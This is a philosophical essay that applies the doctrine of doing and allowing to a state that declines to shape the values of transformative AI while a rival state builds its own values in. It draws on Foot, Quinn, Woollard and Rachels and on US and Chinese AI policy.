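# Doing and allowing when a state declines to shape the values of transformative AI

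## The choice a state faces, and the terms needed to judge it

In moral philosophy, the doctrine of doing and allowing is the claim that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing the same harm. On this view, holding a swimmer's head under water is harder to justify than failing to pull out a swimmer who is already drowning. Most of the literature concerns individuals, such as doctors, passers-by and people at the switch of a runaway trolley. But governments also allow harms they could have prevented. For example, a government that could influence the values of very powerful AI systems might decline to because it doubts that it should choose values for other people. Suppose a rival government has no such doubts and its values win out. Has the first government merely let this happen, or has it done something comparable to imposing values itself?

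Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution did. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that artificial general intelligence, which would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, could match or exceed the Industrial Revolution in its consequences. If such systems come to teach children, advise doctors and draft laws, the values they act on will affect nearly everyone.

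### The two-state case

State A can either shape AI values or abstain. To shape them is to deliberately influence the goals, priorities and limits that AI systems act on, through law, funding, procurement or building the systems itself. If A abstains, State B builds its own values into the systems that most people, in both countries and elsewhere, come to depend on. If A shapes AI values, B's values do not prevail. A knows this, and nobody forces B to build in its values.

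A holds back out of humility. It may be unsure which values are right, or it may be fairly sure but doubt its standing to settle the matter for everyone else. Either way, it worries about imposing values, which means making others live under values they did not accept and cannot easily refuse. B then imposes its own values. The case does not assume that A's values are better than B's, and many of the people who end up under B's values might have resented A's just as much.

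The link between A's abstaining and B's victory is a stipulation, though some leaders talk as if it were a fact. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The scholars who have examined the idea are more doubtful. Rendall and his co-authors find that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether the first country to build such AI could completely dominate the rest, and argue that one country's racing makes its opponents more likely to race. If so, A could help create the rival it fears by pressing ahead.

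Shaping AI's values is also different from racing to build it. A state can build AI at full speed and leave the AI's values to private firms, or slow development down and write strict rules. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate two reasons a state might have for wanting to come first: its own interest, and the belief that its winning would be much better for the world. Only the second reason matters here, since the question is what A owes to other people.

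Stipulating the link means that A has to defend its abstention on moral grounds. Otherwise, A could say that B's values might never have prevailed, or would have prevailed anyway, and the argument would depend on forecasts.

### How an AI system comes to have values

The word "values" here does not imply that a machine cares about anything. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and AI agents, first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing and absorbs many of the assumptions in it. Its developers then have people or other models grade its answers, and train it to make the better-graded kinds of answers more likely. If the graders reward caution about medical advice, the model becomes cautious when giving it.

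Written rules guide much of this. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. These documents set out what a model should refuse and which consideration should take priority when two conflict. After training, a system prompt can add more rules through a standing text that the model receives before the user's question. Separate filters can also block an answer before it reaches the user.

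Governments can influence every one of these points. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of the White House budget office to US agencies, lists what an agency may ask a vendor about a model, including the training steps that affect its factual accuracy, its system prompts, its filters, and its scores on tests for political bias. The list also includes any training done abroad and any change the developer made to comply with another government's regulations. The US government therefore already recognizes that foreign law may have shaped a model its officials use.

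Unlike a law, which binds every company within its reach, a purchase binds only the seller, and only for the product sold. But a developer that changes its model to win a large contract may not bother to keep a separate version for everyone else. A state can therefore shape the values of the models the public uses without regulating anyone.

### Four ways of abstaining

A state can abstain by not building transformative AI and forbidding its companies to build it. It then contributes nothing to the systems that people come to depend on, but it also gives up the means of offering those people an alternative.

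A can instead let companies in its territory build the technology, perhaps with public money, and choose the AI's values themselves. B's values might still prevail, either because A's companies fall behind or because they adapt their models to B's market. A could regulate these companies at any time, so it is less removed from the result than it seems.

A can also build systems with deliberately thin values that answer accurately, obey the law, and lay out several sides of a dispute. This is arguably abstention, because A doesn't promote any contested view of how people should live. But thin values are still values, and somebody must decide what a neutral answer is. There is also a practical difficulty, since a system that defers to whoever operates it will serve B's purposes quite well once B operates it.

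Finally, A can hand the decision to a shared body, such as an international agency in which many states vote. A then abstains by acting, because it signs away a power it held. It is responsible for the body's design, including how easily B could capture it. If the body adopts B's values through a fair procedure, the people who live under those values at least had some representation, and it is less clear that B imposed them.

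We may not be able to judge all the ways a state can decline to shape AI's values alike. Someone who excuses a state for never developing the technology could still blame a state that funded it and took no interest in the values it was given.

### What governments do now

No government abstains completely from shaping AI's values, and the United States, which talks most about neutrality, also does a good deal of shaping. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how AI models work in the private marketplace, which leaves the values of those models to companies. But agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty where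 the evidence is incomplete. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

A vendor can meet the second principle partly by disclosing its system prompt or specifications, so in that respect the principle is weaker than it sounds. But it is far from thin, because the order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology and counts the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of it. People who regard systemic racism as a plain fact will not find this neutral. Any state that tries to build in thin values will meet the same problem, whatever its politics.

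Vought's memorandum of 11 December 2025 turned the order into contract terms. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and it lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it. In October 2026 two large buyers carried it out differently. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, issued a contract clause effective 19 October. The clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding ideological judgments, and calls for contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time. The clause is not yet a permanent regulation, but formal rulemaking will follow, according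 to the law firm Wiley (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*). The Pentagon kept the original principles. In a memo of 20 October, it gave its buyers template contract language and told them that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

China shapes AI values openly and by law. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them to generate content that incites subversion of state power. Treating China as State B and the United States as State A does not fit the record very well. Both governments push their preferences into models, and a reader in Beijing could reverse the labels.

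The nearest thing to a policy of not building transformative AI is a bill that two members of Congress, Sanders and Casar, unveiled on 23 September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would bar any person or entity from developing AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or AI capable of disempowering humanity. It would also pause development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

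Its sponsors also want international agreements banning superintelligence, which the new department would have to work towards with the State Department. According to Roll Call, some critics, including people in the technology industry, still object to a mandatory pause at home before any such agreement exists. The same worry is behind the two-state case. The American president has rejected the general idea behind a shared body with authority over AI values, telling the United Nations that he opposes a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

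A court case shows how unstable it can be to leave values to companies. Anthropic's contracts with the US government prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) describes the dispute. In February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused. In March he determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and his department ordered its removal. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its information systems, whether the department or its contractors put it there, posed a national-security risk of the kind the procurement law covers.

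The appeals ruling may not last. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case. The case is relevant here because it shows that a state can leave AI values to companies as a regulator and still object, as a customer, when a company's limits get in its way.

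### Doing, allowing, enabling and imposing

The everyday examples here come from a vegetable garden. Someone who pours weedkiller on a neighbour's tomatoes *does* harm, because he starts the sequence of events that kills the plants. Someone who watches the tomatoes wilt in a drought, with a hose in her hand, *allows* harm, because she could have prevented it but did not start it. Someone who opens the gate that was keeping the deer out *enables* harm, by removing a barrier that would have stopped it. Philosophers dispute whether enabling is a kind of doing, a kind of allowing or a third thing. A landlord who owns every house in town and requires in every lease that gardens be lawn *imposes* a value on tenants who have nowhere else to rent.

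The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that whether an agent does harm or allows it, the agent could have prevented the bad outcome. So A cannot clear itself by saying that it only allowed B's values to prevail, because that implies A could have stopped them. The dispute is over how much this counts against A.

A's inaction also doesn't settle whether it did something or merely allowed it. Philippa Foot, the British philosopher whose examples started the trolley problem, pointed out that an actor who fails to turn up for a performance spoils it. Spoiling it is something he does, even though he stays at home and performs no relevant action. A natural explanation is that the performance was already planned around his part, since the rest of the cast had rehearsed with him in mind and the audience had bought tickets. If A had promised its allies to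 set standards for AI and they had planned around that promise, its silence might resemble the actor's absence. A would be more like somebody who never auditioned if it had never taken on any such role.

Jonathan Bennett gave an example of the opposite case, in which someone acts but seems only to allow a harm. A benefactor rings her attorney to cancel a direct debit, and a child who depended on the money starves. She seems to have let the child die rather than killed him. By the same reasoning, A might pass a statute and dissolve an agency, and still only allow what B does next. Philosophers disagree about how to classify both examples. But if Foot and Bennett are right, the act/omission distinction, which concerns whether somebody performed an action, does not match the distinction between doing and allowing.

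Three other distinctions get mixed up with it, and *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives cases that pull each of them apart.

Whether an agent does harm or allows it does not depend on intention. A driver who runs somebody over without noticing has killed that person without intending to, while a relative may deliberately let a child drown to inherit his fortune. A's leaders might foresee B's victory and dread it, or privately welcome it. That difference matters a great deal to what we think of them, but if A only allowed the victory, welcoming it does not turn the allowing into a doing.

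Refraining from harm usually takes less effort than preventing it, which is probably why people confuse the difference in effort with the difference between doing and allowing. But preventing a drowning by throwing a life preserver takes almost no effort, while a person in a light vehicle with failed brakes may have to cling hard to a tree to avoid rolling into a pedestrian. If that person lets go, they do the harm. So the effort shaping requires, whether it is one clause in a purchasing contract or a tenth of the national budget, doesn't determine whether A does or allows harm. It may still affect whether A has an excuse.

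Probability causes the most confusion here, because the case stipulates that B will win if A abstains. This makes A's choice decisive, but it doesn't mean that A brings about B's victory, since an outcome can be certain whether an agent causes it or allows it. A poisoner whose doses have a one-in-five chance of failing still kills if they work. The only person able to water a houseplant allows it to die by leaving it dry, even though its death is then guaranteed.

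Whether A did harm or allowed it doesn't depend on how badly A behaved. Parents who fail to feed their children allow them to starve, which is appalling. People who kill in self-defence do harm, often with good justification. If "doing" simply meant the worse kind of conduct, the doctrine of doing and allowing would be true by definition and nobody could learn anything from it.

There are four competing positions on the two-state case. The first holds that A needs far less justification than B, because B imposes its values and A only allows them to prevail. The second holds that doing and allowing never differ morally in themselves, so A is as responsible for the outcome as if it had brought it about with the same motives, foresight and burdens. The third accepts the distinction for private persons but rejects it for states, because a government that declines to act has still chosen a policy.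 The fourth holds that A is not a bystander if it helped build B's capacity or removed something that stood in B's way, because it then contributed to the harm before it decided to abstain.

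## The view that the abstaining state only allows its rival's values to prevail

Anyone who says that State A only allowed B's values to prevail has to show that A allowed the harm of B imposing its values, rather than doing that harm itself, and that this distinction matters. Philippa Foot, Warren Quinn and Fiona Woollard have all tried to draw the distinction for individuals and show that it matters. They draw it differently, but on all three accounts a state that abstains out of humility only allows the harm. They disagree about what would make the state count as doing the harm.

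### Who starts the sequence

In *Killing and Letting Die*, Foot starts from how we explain a death. A coroner who finds that a man died of poisoning picks out one sequence of events, from the poison in his glass to his death, and leaves out countless other facts without which he would have lived. Whoever started that sequence by putting the poison in the glass is the agent of his death. Someone who fails to save a man from a fatal illness ordinarily did not start the sequence that killed him, and so is not the agent of his death.

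*Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out four ways a person can be related to a sequence of events that leads to harm, which Foot described across several papers. A person initiates a sequence by starting it, and sustains it by keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped. Foot counts both as doing harm. A person enables a sequence by removing something that would have stopped it, and forbears to prevent it by declining to take a step that would have stopped it. She counts both as allowing harm.

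Foot compares two rescue cases. In the first, we are racing in a jeep to save five people from the tide when we hear of a sixth person in danger somewhere else. We may leave him and drive on. In the second, the sixth person is stuck on the narrow road ahead and is in danger only if we run him over. In both cases, one person dies if we drive on and five die if we don't, yet most people think we may not drive over him. Foot concludes that we may sometimes allow a fatal sequence of events to continue when we may not start one.

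In the two-state case, the sequence begins when B chooses its values and writes them into the rules that guide its developers. The developers train models to follow those rules, B releases the models, and schools, clinics and courts in both countries come to rely on them. B initiates the sequence. A would sustain it if B's programme were about to run out of chips or money and A kept it supplied, but that does not happen here. A would enable it by removing an obstacle it had put in B's way, but A never put one there. A forbears to prevent the sequence, so it allows the harm.

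A might announce its abstention years before B trains its first model, and it sounds odd to say that A let something continue that had not yet started. Quinn illustrated this difficulty with a man who usually refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace. One day he rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies. He let the neighbour die, although nothing seemed to be threatening the neighbour when he left. Woollard's survey article *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* suggests that timing doesn't matter, and that we should ask whether the sequence is suitably independent of the agent. B's programme seems independent of A in this sense whether it starts before or after A abstains. But Woollard admits that Foot never explains what kind of independence is required. It can't be causal independence, since B's values would not have prevailed if A had acted.

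A's best argument comes from the case of the man stuck on the road. To stop B's values from prevailing, A would apparently have to build its own values into the systems people depend on. Many of those people never accepted A's values either, so A would be starting the same kind of sequence it hoped to prevent.

Foot does make an exception for threats that already exist. Someone at the points may switch a runaway tram from a track with five people on it to a track with one. We may divert a flood towards an area where fewer people would drown, though we may not start a flood to put out a fire. If transformative AI is coming anyway and will carry somebody's values, shaping it could look more like diverting a flood than starting one. But Foot's exception covers cases where diverting the threat spares more people than it kills. Frances Kamm, another defender of the distinction, imagines a trolley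 with five people on each track. It seems clear that a bystander must leave the trolley alone, but if killing were no harder to justify than letting die, he would be free to turn it. A is in much the same position, because the two-state case doesn't assume that A's values are better than B's or that fewer people would resent them.

This argument fails if A can stop B without imposing its own values. Suppose A could require every school and clinic to offer a choice of models with different values, so that people could refuse B's. A would then be like a bystander who can save someone from drowning by throwing a life preserver. A humble state should at least look for such an option before it concludes that shaping AI values would be as bad as letting B do it.

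### The contribution that explains the harm most directly

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, put more weight than Foot did on the difference between acting and not acting. People often contribute to a harm in several ways, and Quinn looks for the contribution that explains the harm most directly. If one contribution explains the harm only by explaining a second, the second is more direct. When we drive the jeep to the five instead of to the sixth person, our driving explains his death only because it explains why we didn't save him. Our most direct contribution is therefore a failure to act, and we allow his death. When he is lying in the road, our most direct contribution is running him over.

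This means a state can take many actions while it abstains. A's parliament might pass a resolution about humility, move the AI budget to hospitals and recall its delegates from a standards meeting. These actions help explain B's victory, but only by explaining why A did not shape AI values. On Quinn's account, that failure is A's most direct contribution to the harm, so A allows it.

Quinn adds the complication that failing to act can sometimes count as killing. In his example, you are on a train, on your way to save some people from drowning, when you see somebody tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you let it run because you want to get where you are going, and it crushes him. Quinn thinks you have killed him, because you used the train's motion for your purpose. If you had left the brake alone for some other reason, and would not have minded somebody else pulling it,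 you would only have let him die.

For Quinn, an agent who holds back so that a harmful thing will continue does the harm rather than allowing it. The passenger in this story meets that condition because he wants the train to keep moving, though he doesn't want anybody to die. The case is therefore compatible with the point that being glad about a harm does not turn allowing it into doing it.

A state could be in the passenger's position. Suppose A's government wants a more docile press but can't get a censorship law through parliament. It leaves B's models alone because it sees that they will steer journalists away from certain subjects. The government is then relying on B's models to achieve what it wanted from the law, and on Quinn's reasoning A's inaction may count as doing. A less sinister government might regret the effect on journalists but leave the models alone because they are cheap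 and its hospitals have come to need them. This is closer to the train case, since the harm is a side effect of something A wants to keep running. Governments are probably tempted in this way more often.

The humble state is different because nothing it wants depends on B's system. One test is how A would react if B's project collapsed because of an engineering failure. A state that had abstained out of humility would have lost nothing, while one that wanted the cheap models would look for another supplier. Asking whether A would mind a third country stopping B is less revealing, because a humble state might well object if that country stopped B by imposing its own values.

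Foot reaches a similar verdict on bad motives for a different reason. She thinks we may not let a beggar die so that we can use his body to save several other people. We would be allowing his death, but aiming at it removes the excuse that allowing usually provides. So neither philosopher offers much of a defense for a state that wants people to live under B's values, whether they call its conduct doing or allowing.

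The train case applies only loosely to states. Quinn designed it for objects, whereas B is a state with its own purposes, which may make A less responsible for what B does. Quinn also considered a single agent, but ministers in a government may vote to abstain for different reasons. One may doubt her right to choose values for foreigners, while another is thinking about the price of hospital software. Quinn gives no rule for combining their motives. A reasonable one might be to ask whether the government would still have abstained without the minister who wanted B's system to succeed.

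In her survey, Woollard makes the more basic complaint that Quinn never explains what counts as an action. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that we can apply the account only if we already know which ways of behaving are actions. Woollard asks why we shouldn't describe pushing a boulder as failing to leave it where it is. Pushing a boulder is clearly an action, but it is harder to say whether a government that decides to leave AI values to the market has acted or failed to act, and Quinn's account gives little help.

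### Whose barrier is missing

In *If This Is My Body*, Woollard (2013) returns to Foot's idea of a sequence and tries to say which facts belong in one. She calls a fact substantial if it can be a link in a sequence. Positive facts, such as the fact that a boulder is rolling downhill, are substantial. Negative facts, such as the fact that no wall stands in the boulder's path, are normally background conditions. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Woollard gives the example of a man killed by a tree that lightning has brought down. If asked how he died, we would mention the lightning, the tree and his skull. We wouldn't mention that he wasn't wearing steel armour, although it would have saved him.

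On this account, an agent does harm if some fact about her behaviour is part of the sequence leading to the harm. She merely allows harm if the relevant facts about her behaviour are all background conditions. Even a vigorous action can be a background condition if it matters only because it left something absent.

Woollard tests this on a case in which Bob will die of a snake bite unless he gets to hospital. A boulder is rolling towards Victor, who can't move. If Bob declines to drive his car into the boulder's path, he allows Victor's death. Now suppose Bob's car is already in the path, and he drives it away to get to hospital. Bob has acted, but Woollard thinks he still only allows the death. If the boulder had been too big for the car to stop, his driving away would have made no difference to Victor, so it matters only because it left the path clear. Finally, suppose the car in the path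 is Victor's, and Bob drives it away. Woollard thinks Bob then does harm.

The last two versions differ only in who owns the car. Woollard argues that Victor's car was protection he had provided for himself, so its absence is more than a background condition for what happens to him. She calls this absence "relatively substantial", meaning that it is part of the sequence leading to Victor's death but not of every sequence it affects. For example, if grass later grows where the car stood, the car's absence is only a background condition for the grass.

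Ownership here doesn't require legal title, and Woollard prefers to speak of belonging. A car that Bob has rented or borrowed belongs to him in this sense because he has a special say over its use for the time being. The same idea explains cases about money. If the interest on your savings has fed a distant village for a year and you withdraw the savings, you allow the villagers to go hungry, whereas you would be doing them harm if the savings were theirs.

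The relevant fact about State A is that it did not shape AI values, which is a negative fact. It matters because A had no rules or systems keeping B's values from reaching the public, which is also a negative fact. Those rules would have been A's own, since its legislature would have passed them and its treasury would have paid to enforce them. A therefore allows the harm. This is also true if A abstains by signing its powers over to an international agency. Signing is an action, but it contributes to B's victory only because A's own rules are absent, much as Bob's driving away matters only because his own car is gone.

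Several changes to the case would alter this result. It would not hold, for example, if the missing barrier had belonged to the people it protected. Woollard counts a barrier as the victim's if a third party provided it for the victim's use. If a group of small countries had paid for a testing institute to protect their citizens from manipulative models, and A closed it because it stood on A's land, A would be like Bob driving off in Victor's car. Someone might go further and say that A's lawmaking powers belong to its citizens. That depends on whether a state has anything of its own in the way that a person has a body.

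The result also changes if something of A's is part of the threat. Jonathan Schaffer pointed out that in many guns, pulling the trigger merely moves a small catch, called the sear, that was holding back a coiled spring. A man who fires his own gun might therefore seem only to remove his own barrier. Woollard answers that the sear is part of what makes the gun dangerous, because without it the spring would not be under pressure, so the man does harm. This is a problem for a state that abstains by building systems with deliberately thin values, though not for one that never built any. If B takes over one of A's systems and uses it to spread B's values, something A built is part of the harmful sequence.

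B might also be less independent than it looks. We say that Elizabeth I killed Mary, Queen of Scots, because the executioner acted on Elizabeth's orders. Similarly, if B were a client of A's and built its values into the AI on A's instructions, A could not call itself a bystander. But in the two-state case, B is a rival that makes its own decisions.

Expectations are harder to deal with. In her 2015 book *Doing and Allowing Harm*, Woollard says that a negative fact can be substantial if it goes against what we normally take for granted. She uses this to explain why someone who pumps the oxygen out of a bedroom kills the person asleep there, even though the absence of oxygen is a negative fact, and how an actor ruins a performance by staying at home. Her earlier paper, *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences* (2008), describes the actor as initiating a very short sequence by his omission.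 If the whole world took it for granted that A would set the standards for AI, A's failure to do so might also be a substantial fact, and A might count as doing harm.

Reviewers have found this the weakest part of the account. Blair (2015), in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, describes a war zone where bombs that suck the oxygen from the air have been going off for years. Nobody there is surprised to find the oxygen gone, so the account apparently implies that somebody who sets off another bomb only allows people to suffocate. *Doing and Allowing Harm*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes a similar case. Only Peter knows that a cave on Mars contains a pocket of breathable air. He finds his enemy Paul in the cave with an empty tank and pumps the air out. Peter has plainly killed Paul, even though everyone else takes it for granted that Mars has no air to breathe.

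Both cases suggest that what people are used to is a poor guide to who does harm. It would be strange if B's imposition became a mere allowing because B repeated it until nobody was surprised, and nearly as strange if A counted as doing what B does because other countries were used to A leading. Expectations seem to matter more when the agent has invited them, as the actor did by taking the part. In a thesis on the distinction between doing and allowing, Colombo argues that it is morally relevant but that there is not always a fact about how to draw it. There may be no such fact in the case of a state whose allies half expect it to act, but this is less plausible for a state that made no promises, built nothing and removed nothing.

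### Why doing harm needs the stronger justification

The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews distinguishes two versions of the doctrine of doing and allowing. On the first, we usually may not do harm to avoid allowing a greater harm. On the second, a sacrifice can be large enough to excuse us for allowing a harm but not for doing it. A state that abstains because shaping AI would be ruinously expensive is relying on the claim about sacrifice. A humble state abstains because it thinks shaping AI would wrong the people who had to live with the result, so it needs the claim about greater harms. Woollard mostly defends the claim about sacrifice, though she thinks similar considerations support both.

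Foot's defence rests on rights. A negative right is a right against interference, and a positive right is a right to goods or services. Interfering with people usually takes more justification than withholding help. We may give a scarce drug to five patients instead of one who needs five times the usual dose, but we may not cut one patient up for spare parts to save five. According to Foot, interference means breaking into an existing sequence of events and starting a new one, which is why doing harm typically violates negative rights while allowing it does not. On this view, people have a negative right against B imposing its values on them and, at most, a positive right to A's protection from B.

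This matches what most people think, but in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, Woollard points out that it only replaces the question of why doing harm is harder to justify with the question of why negative rights are stronger.

Quinn tried to answer this by elimination. If positive rights were stronger, we would have to kill two people when that was the only way to save one. But the two would then be in mortal danger themselves, so they would have positive rights to be saved, which together would outweigh the one person's. Quinn concludes that this arrangement is incoherent. If the two kinds of right were equally strong, we could destroy somebody's body whenever others stood to gain more than he stood to lose. He would be safe when his loss was greater, but his own wishes would add nothing to that protection. His body, Quinn writes, "seems rather to belong to the human community".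 For it to be his, his say has to be able to override the greater needs of others, so negative rights must be stronger.

Quinn thought this applied to a person's mind as well as his body, which makes it relevant to A. Parents have little real say over the values their children learn if a government may replace those values whenever it calculates that most people would benefit, even if that government is A and its calculations are honest. Still, running a man over destroys the body that belongs to him, while people who use a chatbot with a point of view can still argue with it. Quinn's argument therefore applies more strongly the more completely the AI's values close off alternatives.

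In the best-known objection to Quinn, Frances Howard-Snyder argues that he shows, at most, that some rights must be strong enough to withstand the needs of others, not that these must be rights against having harm done to us. We could give rights over the upper half of the body priority over rights concerning the lower half, and people would still have some say that others' needs could not override. That would be arbitrary, but she says its rationale is no worse than Quinn's, and she calls his argument "a funny sort of defense of negative rights".

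Woollard thinks Quinn was right about belonging and that Howard-Snyder has found a real gap. She fills it with the idea of imposition, which means intruding into what is properly someone else's and so covers more than imposing values. If a driver hits a pedestrian, the driver's behaviour intrudes on the pedestrian's body, which she calls causal imposition. If morality required the driver to swerve into a falling tree to save the pedestrian, the pedestrian's need would intrude on the driver, who would have to put his body and car at the pedestrian's disposal. She calls this normative imposition.

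Woollard argues that something belongs to us only if we are protected from two kinds of intrusion. A car is hardly mine if other people may take it apart whenever they need the pieces, or if I have to check whether anybody needs it more before I drive to work. A rule against doing harm protects us from the first kind, and a permission to allow harm protects us from the second. Rights over only the upper half of the body would provide neither protection. Woollard therefore thinks that belonging requires the doctrine of doing and allowing in particular, and that anybody who rejects the doctrine has to accept that not even our own bodies belong to us.

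A critic could reply that we might have a slightly different relation to our bodies, one that protected us equally from harm others do and harm they allow. Woollard answers that this protection would defeat itself. If nobody may allow harm to come to my body, others must make their bodies available to prevent it, and I must do the same for them. We would all gain some protection but lose the freedom to use our bodies for our own purposes.

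On Woollard's argument, the permission to allow harm protects the agent's own body and belongings, and it is far from obvious that a government has anything comparable to protect. But the rule against doing harm rests on what belongs to the victims, so it would still protect the people whose lives State A would reshape, even if A had nothing of its own to protect. Woollard makes a similar point about a rare tree, to which nothing can belong. We have reasons not to destroy the tree and not to let it die, but only the reason to save it has to compete with our freedom to use what is ours. The doctrine can therefore apply when only one of the two parties has belongings. For A, it might make shaping the AI's values hard to justify without giving A a general permission to allow harm.

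The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions whether the two halves of Woollard's project fit together. Woollard works out what counts as doing harm from how we classify cases, but she defends the doctrine by appealing to the protection we need, and nothing guarantees that these will match. The reviewer imagines a town where almost everyone goes to church and everyone is expected to. Staying at home goes against what people take for granted, so it could count as doing harm if something bad followed from it. But a rule requiring the one non-believer to attend would intrude on him, and the doctrine was supposed to prevent intrusion. A state that never asked to lead on AI could likewise object that a requirement to act intrudes on it. The reviewer does not think this problem damages Woollard's central argument about belonging. It also does not affect a version of the two-state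 case in which nobody expected anything of A.

Samuel Scheffler defends the distinction without relying on ownership. To hold ourselves to any moral requirement, he argues, we have to see ourselves as agents whose task is to regulate our own conduct. Regulating our conduct is something we do, so we already attach special importance to what we do over what we merely fail to prevent. Scheffler then argues that moral requirements have to reflect this. A morality that only required us to make the best use of every opportunity to affect the world would make each of us an instrument for producing good outcomes. But when we blame people, we think they deserve it, whether or not blaming them does any good. Scheffler thinks we can't stably combine this attitude with a purely instrumental morality.

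Scheffler's argument suits A better than arguments about bodies do, because we also blame governments and expect them to answer for their conduct. Its later step is weaker than its earlier one, though. We can think somebody fully deserves blame for failing to save a child, so taking blame seriously does not by itself show that failing to save must be easier to justify than killing. Scheffler also argues only that we need some distinction of roughly this kind, and he leaves others to say where it falls. A critic could therefore accept his whole argument and still put A on the wrong side of the line.

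### When allowing is still wrong

None of these philosophers thinks that allowing harm is generally innocent. Foot says we often have a strict duty to prevent harm, and that refusing to help can be a gross failure of charity even when nobody has a right to our help. Leaving a child to drown in a bath may be as bad as holding the child under, because we owe children care. Governments also owe their citizens protection. A's citizens could therefore have a strong claim to its protection that people in other countries lack, and A could not answer that claim by pointing out that B started the sequence.

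Woollard sets the demands on individuals fairly high. In her interview with Marshall, she says that somebody who can save a child from a pond must do so even if the rescue will almost certainly break the rescuer's legs. A duty to make such large sacrifices is compatible with our bodies belonging to us because emergencies are rare. Woollard limits this duty to people who are personally involved, and being the only one who can help is one way of being involved. By stipulation, only A can stop B. If A could do so with little sacrifice and without imposing its own values, a person in A's place would have no excuse under Woollard's account.

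She also thinks the saver whose interest feeds the village may have to give the villagers notice before withdrawing the money, even though withdrawing it only allows them to go hungry. A state that has led on AI standards for years may similarly owe its allies a warning and time to make other arrangements before it stops.

Quinn explains why an unjustified allowing can be as bad as an unjustified doing. You have a right that neither the police nor your neighbours enter your home without permission. The right against the police is easier to override, since they may have good reasons to come in that a neighbour would not. But when the police break in without a good reason, it is at least as bad as when a neighbour does. How much justification an act needs is therefore a separate question from how badly someone behaves by acting without it. Quinn thinks that blame depends mostly on motive and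 on the harm the agent expected. A government that could easily have protected people, expected them to suffer, and called its indifference humility might therefore deserve as much blame as B.

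## The view that doing and allowing never differ in themselves

Foot and Quinn accept that allowing a harm can be as bad as doing one when the agent had no good reason to allow it. Some philosophers go further and deny that the difference between doing and allowing ever matters in itself. Bennett (1980), in *Morality and Consequences*, calls this the neutrality thesis. On this view, killing usually seems worse than letting die because killers tend to have worse motives, or could more easily have held back. When two cases involve the same motives, the same foresight and the same sacrifice needed to avoid the harm, the distinction makes no moral difference. State A would then be as responsible for B's values as for its own.

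The neutrality thesis doesn't imply that A ought to shape AI values. The two-state case does not assume that A's values are better than B's, and if the two outcomes are equally bad, the thesis gives A no reason to prefer either. But if the thesis is true, A can't argue that abstaining is morally safer because it would only allow harm rather than do it. A would have to compare how people would live under each set of values, and its doubts about its own judgement would apply to B's values as much as to its own.

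The thesis is appealing from the victims' point of view. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, an essay from the blog Hands and Cities, objects that distinctions like the one between doing and allowing don't matter in the right way to the people who stand to suffer the harm. A parent whose child learns obedience from B's tutoring system will take little comfort from hearing that A merely allowed it. Still, the parent may care a good deal about who did it, since that affects who owes the family an explanation.

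### Two men and a drowning child

The best-known argument against the distinction comes from medical ethics. In *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, Rachels (1975) attacked an American Medical Association statement that condemned mercy killing but allowed patients and their families to stop extraordinary treatment when death was imminent. He thought the statement relied on a moral difference between killing and letting die, and he devised two cases to test whether there is one.

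Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones has the same motive and plan for his own young cousin, but as he enters the bathroom, the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands ready to push the boy's head back under, but the boy drowns without his help. Rachels argues that if letting someone die were less bad in itself than killing them, "I only let him die" would be at least a partial excuse for Jones, and it is no excuse at all. He suggests that we believe killing is worse in itself because most of the killings we hear about are murders, while most of the cases of letting die involve humane doctors, and so we mistake a difference in motive for a difference between killing and letting die.

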